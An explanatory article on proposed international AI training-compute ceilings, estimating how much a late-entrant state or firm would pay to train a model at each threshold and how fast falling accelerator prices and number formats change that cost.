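# Falling hardware costs and the price of reaching a fixed AI training-compute ceiling

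## Training-compute ceilings and the states and firms that start late

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one AI model. Since 2023 several authors have proposed such a limit as the core of an international agreement to prevent or delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields. As of December 2026 no state has put one into force. The well-known proposals set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The price of an operation changes from year to year. If chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do, many more states and firms will be able to afford a training run that few could pay for when the agreement began.

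### What a ceiling counts

Most current AI models are neural networks, which contain very large sets of numbers, called weights, that determine the network's output for a given input. In a training run, computers feed the network data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre describes the largest runs as massive computational experiments on specialized hardware. Developers usually start with pre-training, a long stage on a broad body of data, and then do post-training, a shorter stage that teaches the model to follow instructions or work through problems.

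Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers that have a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. The chips used are accelerators, which are designed for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100.

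Cloud companies rent GPUs by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, says in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That is about 280,000 GPU-hours. A thousand H100s, each working at the same rate, would use the same number of GPU-hours but finish in about twelve days.

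MIRI's team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but its draft agreement limits training FLOP because nobody knows a model's capabilities until after its training, which may be too late. A developer can estimate the FLOP before a run starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure. FLOP also tracks capability roughly, and cost more closely. Hardware is easier to control than software because so few companies make it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Governments already use their influence over computing for other purposes, such as restricting the flow of chips to rival countries or subsidizing computing for favored sectors (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024).

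Proposals differ on which operations count toward a ceiling. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's treaty text, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023), defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, this would exclude training operations on shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Aguirre's definition, in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, is much wider. It includes data preparation and fine-tuning, and if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, it also includes the larger model's training. It excludes trial models that developers discard along the way, which matters a good deal for what a leading company could still do under a ceiling.

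### The proposed levels

Like Miotti's and Aguirre's texts, two other drafts ban training outright above a stated amount of compute. One is MIRI's full agreement, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other is Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

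| Proposal | Date | Ban on training above | Lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Safety regulation from 10^21 |
| Bilge, as in Scholefield and colleagues | 2023 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^23, only a joint international laboratory may train |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Registration from 10^25 |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Advance approval and monitoring from 10^22 |

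Scholefield and colleagues' review lists Miotti and Wasil's threshold as 10^21 FLOP, but that is where regulation starts; the ban starts at 10^24. The EU and the US have set similar thresholds without banning training above them. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

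A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would set the limit well below the largest models of its day. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By 2025 some 30 models had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. MIRI's team chose the low figure, which it estimates would allow a run of about a million dollars, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. His example also includes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run a finished model. That is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s, at the rate per chip implied by MIRI's figure.

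The drafts also differ over existing models. Under Miotti and Wasil's text, states would prohibit the possession and use of any system above the ceiling. MIRI's draft would let people keep using pre-agreement models of any size and post-train them further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. A newcomer that trained up to MIRI's ceiling could therefore still face rivals whose models it could not lawfully match.

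In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the United States and China verify each other's slowdown and raise a limit on AI capabilities step by step, delaying superintelligence to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that other companies and countries would catch up as a by-product, because the leaders would forgo a runaway acceleration of research and publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, anyone could also buy computing time in the data centers that house frontier research.

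In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). By mid-September President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China, and Xi Jinping, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, was offering developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive behind the industry's pacing proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the US and China might not be achievable. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist, and the Plan A team gives something like its own plan a 5–20% chance.

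### Who starts late

A late entrant is a state or firm that wants to train a model near the ceiling but has not yet done so. Nearly every country fits this definition. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

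Late entrants lack chips more than they lack people or ideas. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* urges mid-sized "bridge powers" to pool their resources, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Most of the data behind frontier models is already public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how methods spread as researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information. A laboratory that learns this way still has to pay for its own training run, but it avoids much of the cost of research, which is the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit.

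### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard account of what happens as that run gets cheaper. Their model has two steps. A sum of money *i* buys a number of operations *b*, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and those operations yield a model of performance *p*, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

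b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money each year, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys higher performance each year. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over the same years, anyone who could still spend $1,000 became able to train a better classifier.

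Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can afford a certain new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it, then the company, and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has a stronger one. Cheaper compute therefore spreads old capabilities without closing the gap between them. In practice the gap has tended to widen, because the leaders have also raised their spending faster than anyone else.

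They allow that laggards can catch up in one situation, when performance is no longer worth improving. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now improves them very little. In such cases the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller actors narrow the gap.

A legal ceiling would have a similar effect through a different mechanism. It limits *b*, the number of operations, so the leader's largest run is either what its money can buy or the legal maximum *B*, whichever is smaller. Suppose a leader can spend a thousand times as much on a run as a late entrant can. Without a ceiling, a tenfold fall in the price of an operation gives each of them ten times the FLOP, and the leader's run remains a thousand times larger. If the ceiling is set at exactly what the leader can afford at the start, the same fall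 in price takes the late entrant from a thousandth of the ceiling to a hundredth. After two more such falls, the late entrant reaches the ceiling, while the leader's largest run has not grown.

The leader still has an advantage. Its old budget now pays for a thousand runs at the ceiling, or for far more small experiments, which developers use to find better algorithms. Under Aguirre's counting rule, discarded trials would not count toward the total. MIRI's draft is stricter. States would restrict research into more efficient training and better chips, and monitored runs could use only algorithms that predate the agreement. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would go unmonitored, though, and MIRI's team admits it is gambling that illicit research at that scale would not be enough for superintelligence.

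Cheaper chips also make finished models cheaper to use. A leader can run more copies of a model than its rivals, or run them faster, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to remain an advantage even where performance has leveled off. Aguirre's cap on running speed would limit this advantage, but the MIRI draft contains no such cap on permitted models. Leaders may also keep customers who have built their work around an existing product. So a late entrant that can pay for a training run at the ceiling can match the leaders' largest permitted run, but may still trail them in most other respects.

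### Why a fixed count is not a fixed capability

A ceiling in FLOP fixes *b* but not f_a. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and its team suspects that the recent pace is much faster. If it falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. The same legal limit would then permit a considerably stronger model. More post-training, better data and longer computation when a model answers a question can raise capability further.

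The price of a given capability thus falls much faster than the price of an operation. An older projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had the cost of training to a given capability falling about a thousandfold in five years, from hardware and algorithms together. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for a factor of 243, which leaves a factor of about four for hardware. This division is rough because the two figures come from different sources, but it suggests that reading forecasts of cheaper capability as forecasts of cheaper FLOP could greatly overstate how fast the price of compute will fall.

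The ceiling would have to change over time, and both proposals allow for this. Miotti and Wasil's treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and Aguirre's agency could lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Lowering the ceiling would also reduce the cost of the largest lawful run. If regulators cut the ceiling threefold each year to hold capability steady, that cost would fall threefold a year even if chips stopped improving.

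Cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching a ceiling for late entrants, but they also lower the cost of secretly exceeding it, which makes the ceiling harder to enforce. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the plan, warns that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements between states that do not trust each other will become impossible. He expects this to happen within a few decades.

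### The falling bill

How fast, then, does the bill for a run at a fixed ceiling fall, and what slows the fall? If one dollar buys *h* operations, a run at the ceiling costs *B*/*h*. If *h* doubles every *T* years, the cost after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/T).

Here *h* is the computation a buyer actually gets per dollar, after accounting for the chip designer's profit, memory, electricity and the time chips sit idle waiting for data. An obstacle that makes the same run *m* times as expensive has a cost multiplier of *m*. The obstacle's delay is the time hardware progress needs to cancel that increase, which is T × log₂(m) years, where T is the doubling time of *h*. For instance, export controls that doubled a country's bill would delay it by one doubling time, and an obstacle that quadrupled the bill would delay it by two, whether the ceiling was 10^24 or 10^27.

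## From a compute ceiling to a bill

The bill for a training run is the number of GPU-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of a GPU-hour. The number of hours depends on the chip's rated speed and on how much of that speed the run puts to use:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run uses for useful arithmetic, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026) use the same formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate what AI companies spend on their models.

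### A run on rented H100s

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches this only when it can skip zeros in the data. The peak for ordinary training arithmetic is half that, about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, which an experienced team can reach, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 700,000 GPU-hours.

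In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53. The index gives large rentals more weight, so it is probably closer to what someone renting 700,000 hours would pay. The run costs about $1.9 million at $2.74 an hour and about $2.5 million at $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rents were falling and some servers were unsold by late November, so $2.74 may already be a little high.

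| Ceiling (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Rental bill | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.9 million | 290 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $19 million | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $190 million | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.9 billion | 290,000 |

The bill rises in proportion to FLOP. Bilge's ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, comes to about $48 million. The bottom row is more hypothetical than the others, because renting 290,000 H100s at once would raise the price. The largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips.

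A developer can use fewer chips for longer and pay the same total rent, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep a training run under about nine months. About 110 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization and hourly price. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training, partly because the Chinese companies they study use the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Training with 10^24 FLOP then costs between $1.2 million, at the highest utilization and lowest price, and $5.6 million, at the lowest utilization and highest price.

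Post-training can cost more per operation than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and its developers adjust it toward the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes up most of the chips' time and uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume only 5–20% utilization, which makes each operation two to eight times as expensive as it is at 40%. Reaching MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $190,000 at 40% utilization, but $1.5 million at 5%.

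### Checking the formula against real runs

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, about half the figure in the table, possibly because it assumed the chips would run at peak speed. Its estimate of 730 days on sixteen H100s makes that assumption, since each chip would have to perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, a peak that no real training run sustains. If MIRI made the same assumption about cost, 280,000 GPU-hours at $2.74 would come to about $770,000, or roughly a million. At 40% utilization, the sixteen chips would need five years, which would give inspectors much longer to find them.

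The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually complete breakdown of the training costs for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which brought the total to $5.576 million.

The report also contains what one needs to work out the FLOP. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), a network does about six operations per weight. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce its prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

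6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilization, the formula gives 2.3 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek's pre-training, about 13% fewer than the company reported. DeepSeek got about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, even with some help from 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip can process twice as fast. At October 2026 rental prices, DeepSeek's total hours would cost $7.6 million instead of $5.6 million.

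*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests a general model of training costs on the same run and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours. Both figures are close to DeepSeek's, but the predicted bill of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because the model assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

Other developers have published their GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own model, collects several of these figures, including those for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and for Apertus-70B. Apertus-70B, a Swiss public-sector model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and used all 70 billion of its weights for each one.

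| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported GPU-hours | Formula at 40% utilization | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million | 4.4 million | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 (MIRI's estimate) | 2.1 million | 3.5 million | 67% |

The gpt-oss figure looks too good, so either MIRI's estimate of its compute is too high or OpenAI did much of the training in lower-precision arithmetic. Apertus is probably the best guide to what a late entrant would pay, because a public project trained it rather than a leading AI company. Its GPU-hours would cost about $16 million at $2.74 an hour, a third more than the formula predicts. A newcomer that used its hardware as efficiently as the Apertus team would pay about $2.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

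Adapting someone else's model is far cheaper than training a new one. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B is a version of Meta's Llama for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers trained Llama on another 200 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Including later tuning, they used about 76,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $210,000 at the H100 rental price. The extra training would fall just under MIRI's limit on post-training.

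### Buying the chips instead

Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, for the card or module alone. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two factors for converting this into the price of a working cluster. It compares the prices of three older Nvidia GPUs with those of servers containing eight of them, and finds that a server cost 1.64 times as much as its GPUs on average. Networking between the servers adds 23%. Together, these factors bring the hardware cost per H100 to about $52,000. The 290 H100s needed for a 100-day run at 10^24 FLOP would therefore cost about $15 million, and the 290,000 needed for one at 10^27 FLOP would cost about $15 billion.

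Very large buyers seem to pay less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, which is $35,000 per chip.

The owner still has the cluster after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run. They assume a chip loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips offer more performance for the money. A $15 million cluster would lose about 8.5% of its value, or $1.3 million, in 100 days. By the same method, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million including electricity, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high across the leading models in their data.

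This way of counting suits a company that has other work for its chips or can sell them on. A government that bought 290 H100s for a single run and then left them idle would have spent the whole $15 million, eight times the rental bill. Owning beats renting only if the chips stay busy enough:

share of hours in use > K / (L × 8,760 × r)

*K* is the full cost of owning one GPU over its working life, *L* is that life in years, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and *r* is the hourly rent. This share is different from utilization, because a chip can be busy all day and still reach only 40% of its peak speed.

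An H100 server costs about $43,000 per GPU. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a typical one-gigawatt AI data center. The rest goes mainly to networking, the building, its power supply and running costs. If servers made up the same share here, *K* would be about $71,000. Over five years that is $1.62 an hour for a chip that is never idle, so owning is cheaper than renting at $2.74 an hour if the chips are in use more than 59% of the time. If they last only four years, the threshold rises to 74%. If they last three, they would have to be in use almost all the time.

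A late entrant that trains one model a year for 100 days keeps its chips busy 27% of the time, so it should rent unless it can find at least another four months of work for them every year. *Ownership vs Rental*, an interactive cost model set to Irish conditions, starts from a cluster of 800 GPUs in use 65% of the time. At that utilization, an owned GPU-hour costs about $2.50 on the figures above, and a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.75 million, only 9% less than renting. The saving may be even smaller in practice, because a small owner has to spread the cost of a building and its technicians over hundreds of chips instead of hundreds of thousands.

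Renting is least attractive when short contracts carry a large premium, as they did in 2026 for newer hardware. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data center. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building the same capacity cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. At the short-term price, a renter would have paid the full cost of building that capacity in less than a year and a half.

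A buyer in 2026 would probably choose a newer chip than the H100. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives a five-year cost of $1.013 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $2.85 per GPU-hour, close to the cost of renting an H100, and the B300 is more than twice as fast. The estimate assumes constant use and covers a single server, so a training cluster would have the added cost of networking.

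### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Such work usually costs more than the final run. Developers test ideas at smaller scale before committing to a large run, and some of those tests fail.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. To account for other runs, they multiplied the compute used in the final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a few developers' disclosures about their other runs. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14% to its compute, and OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the final run. For staff, they estimated how much of their time the contributors listed in each model's paper had spent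 on the model, then multiplied that by typical pay at large AI companies, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares.

| Part of development cost | Counting shares given to staff | Leaving shares out |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff figures are uncertain because, for three of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor gave about 20% of their working time, within a range of 5% to 80%. They left out the cost of acquiring data, the cost of the data center beyond the cluster, and interest on loans.

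Newer evidence suggests that the final run is an even smaller part of the whole. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs behind each company's released models made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. Total computing for research and development therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

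Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research computing over a year, including basic research and models it never released. A late entrant building a single model should be nearer the lower multiples, especially if it can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings. MiniMax's high share is consistent with them, but it depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and Z.ai's share is hardly higher than OpenAI's.

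One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Aguirre's counting rule would make distillation much less useful under a ceiling. MIRI's restrictions on new algorithms would limit what developers could experiment with.

With the median multiple from Cottier and colleagues, the computing for a 10^24 program costs $4.2 million, compared with $1.9 million for the final run alone. At OpenAI's ratio it would cost $20 million. Staff are an additional expense, and at this scale they may cost more than the computing. Twenty-five people working full-time for a year at $330,000 each would cost about $8 million, over four times the final run. At 10^27, by contrast, even a full-time team as large as GPT-4's 284 listed contributors would cost about $94 million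 a year, or 5% of the final run.

Better chips lower the cost of computing but not the cost of researchers. If the price of an operation fell tenfold, the final run at 10^24 FLOP would cost about $190,000, but the team of twenty-five would still cost $8 million a year. Near the lowest proposed ceiling, hardware progress therefore soon stops making much difference to the total cost. At 10^27 FLOP, almost the whole bill is for computing, so the total falls nearly as fast as the price of an operation.

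## How fast accelerators improve per dollar

The price of an operation depends first on the chip's performance per dollar, which is its peak speed divided by its purchase price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has measured this in the most detail. It found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Over a longer period, the performance per dollar of individual chip models improved by about 37% a year. After ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computation at the 49% rate, but only 23 times as much at the 37% rate.

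### What buyers got for their money

To arrive at 49%, Epoch AI estimated the quarterly sales of 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Chips that account for more of the spending therefore affect the average more. Epoch multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits (binary digits) in the numbers it processes. An H100 works twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, but both speeds come to about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second, so using the 8-bit speed doesn't raise its measured performance.

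After adjusting for inflation, Epoch found that a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. The exponential curve that best fits the twelve quarters grows 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years.

The actual course was much less even. The averages below come from combining Epoch's figures for each chip.

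| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. Most spending went to the H100, and Epoch's estimate of its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, first as the GB200 and later as the GB300, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. By the end of 2025 most buyers had switched, and average performance per dollar rose less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters.

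This timing affects the headline figure of 49% a year. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in the two and three-quarter years from the first quarter to the last, which is only 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because the series starts flat, climbs quickly and begins to level off at the end. The data cover only one change of hardware generation, so it is hard to say how much of the 49% will last.

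### Why other measurements are lower

To estimate the trend for individual chips, Epoch AI compares leading GPUs at their release prices, without weighting them by how many Nvidia sold. It divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the figure includes some of the surrounding hardware. An earlier version of this trend, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was slightly slower.

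The longest of these series covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI studied them in 2022 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It improved faster for the GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, and more slowly for the best-value GPU of each month.

| Measurement | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
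| Individual leading chips | about 37% | 2.2 years |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Best-value GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | 26% | 3.0 years |

Part of the difference arises because average performance per dollar across purchases rises both when a company releases a better chip and when buyers switch to a better one that was already on sale. This problem affected the 2022 study's data on machine-learning GPUs. The study suggests that laboratories may simply have been choosing better GPUs over time, and it treats 2.5 years as the more reliable estimate.

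The fitted growth rate also depends on the number format. According to Epoch AI's data on chip speeds, the GB200 and the GB300 have the same 16-bit peak, about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Yet the GB300 scores a third higher in the study of purchases, probably because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help a developer who trains in 16 bits. If the GB300 had the GB200's score, the fitted growth rate would drop from 49% to about 43%.

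A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance by Epoch's bit-weighted measure. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or about 47% a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only about 120 times as fast, which reduces the gain to 22-fold, or 39% a year. For 16-bit training, a rate near 40% looks more realistic than 49%.

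Inflation makes less difference. Epoch's 49% becomes 45% without an inflation adjustment, because a dollar was worth less in 2025 than in 2023. The study of purchases adjusts using consumer prices, while the trend for individual chips uses an index of what data-processing businesses charge. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also adjusts for consumer prices, but it charts 32-bit speed, which understates what modern training runs can get from a chip.

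Much faster declines are usually in the price of a given capability. For example, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms as the largest cause.

### What the measurements leave out

The 49% figure covers only the price of the card or module. Servers and networking, which roughly double the cost of an H100, may not get cheaper per operation at the same pace. If performance per dollar rose 49% in a year for chips and 20% for the other half of the cluster's cost, it would rise only 33% for the whole cluster.

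Actual prices also vary by customer, quantity and date. Epoch lowers its price for the H100 each year but keeps each other chip's price fixed, so it misses later discounts on those chips. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

Gains in peak speed can overstate or understate gains in actual performance, because utilization varies with software, memory and the links between chips. Recent chips have improved more at running finished models than their peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training depends less on memory than running agents does, so it probably gained less.

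### Number formats and the count of operations

A computer stores each number in bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number barely more than one. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Wehrstedt's *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell* lists a Blackwell GPU at 2.6 × 10^15 operations a second in 16 bits and 5.1 × 10^15 in 8 bits.

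Training speeds up by less than that because chips spend some of their time moving data, and developers keep the steps more sensitive to rounding errors in wider formats. NVIDIA reports that training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats processes data up to 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit training, with nearly the same model quality. A 1.6-fold speedup would cut a $1.9 million bill to about $1.2 million on the same hardware.

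Whether lower-precision formats make a ceiling cheaper to reach depends on how the agreement counts operations. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues count both the equivalent number of 16-bit operations in a run and the actual number in whatever format the developer used, then apply the higher count. If equivalence is proportional to bit width, a 32-bit operation counts as two, but an 8-bit operation still counts as one. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations therefore can't run more of them under the ceiling, but pays less for each one.

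The draft's limit on unmonitored hardware, by contrast, allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s or their equivalent, and for other chips it weights speed by the bit width of the number format. Sixteen H100s therefore stay within the limit in any format. Switching from 16 bits to 8 would cut the time they need to reach 10^24 operations at peak speed from two years to one.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI based their cost estimate on 8-bit training on rented B200s, a Blackwell GPU, at 50% utilization. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 126,000 GPU-hours, so their estimate of around a million dollars implies a rent of roughly $8 an hour. These assumptions explain the low estimate better than an assumption that the chips run at peak speed.

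Industry practice also counts low-precision operations in full. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of leading AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, because the number of operations is the main driver of capability. It excludes operations that only repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Developers still pay for the chip time those operations take, so a run can cost more than an estimate based on its official count.

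Aguirre mostly relies on training compute "as customarily reported". The customary methods mostly ignore number format. Epoch AI, for example, prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's design and training data.

Estimating training compute from chip use is riskier because the inspector has to know the number format. If a developer trained in 8 bits and the inspector assumed 16, the estimate could be half the true figure. According to PPC Land, EU guidelines accept estimates based on either GPU use or model design if they are accurate to within 30%, and a mistake about the format could easily exceed that margin.

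An agreement could weight each operation by its bit width, as Epoch does when it compares chips. Switching to 8 bits would then not make the ceiling cheaper to reach, but it would allow twice as many operations under it. If the Frontier Model Forum is right about what drives capability, the resulting models would be stronger. For an agreement meant to limit capability, that is probably a worse problem than a ceiling that is cheaper to reach.

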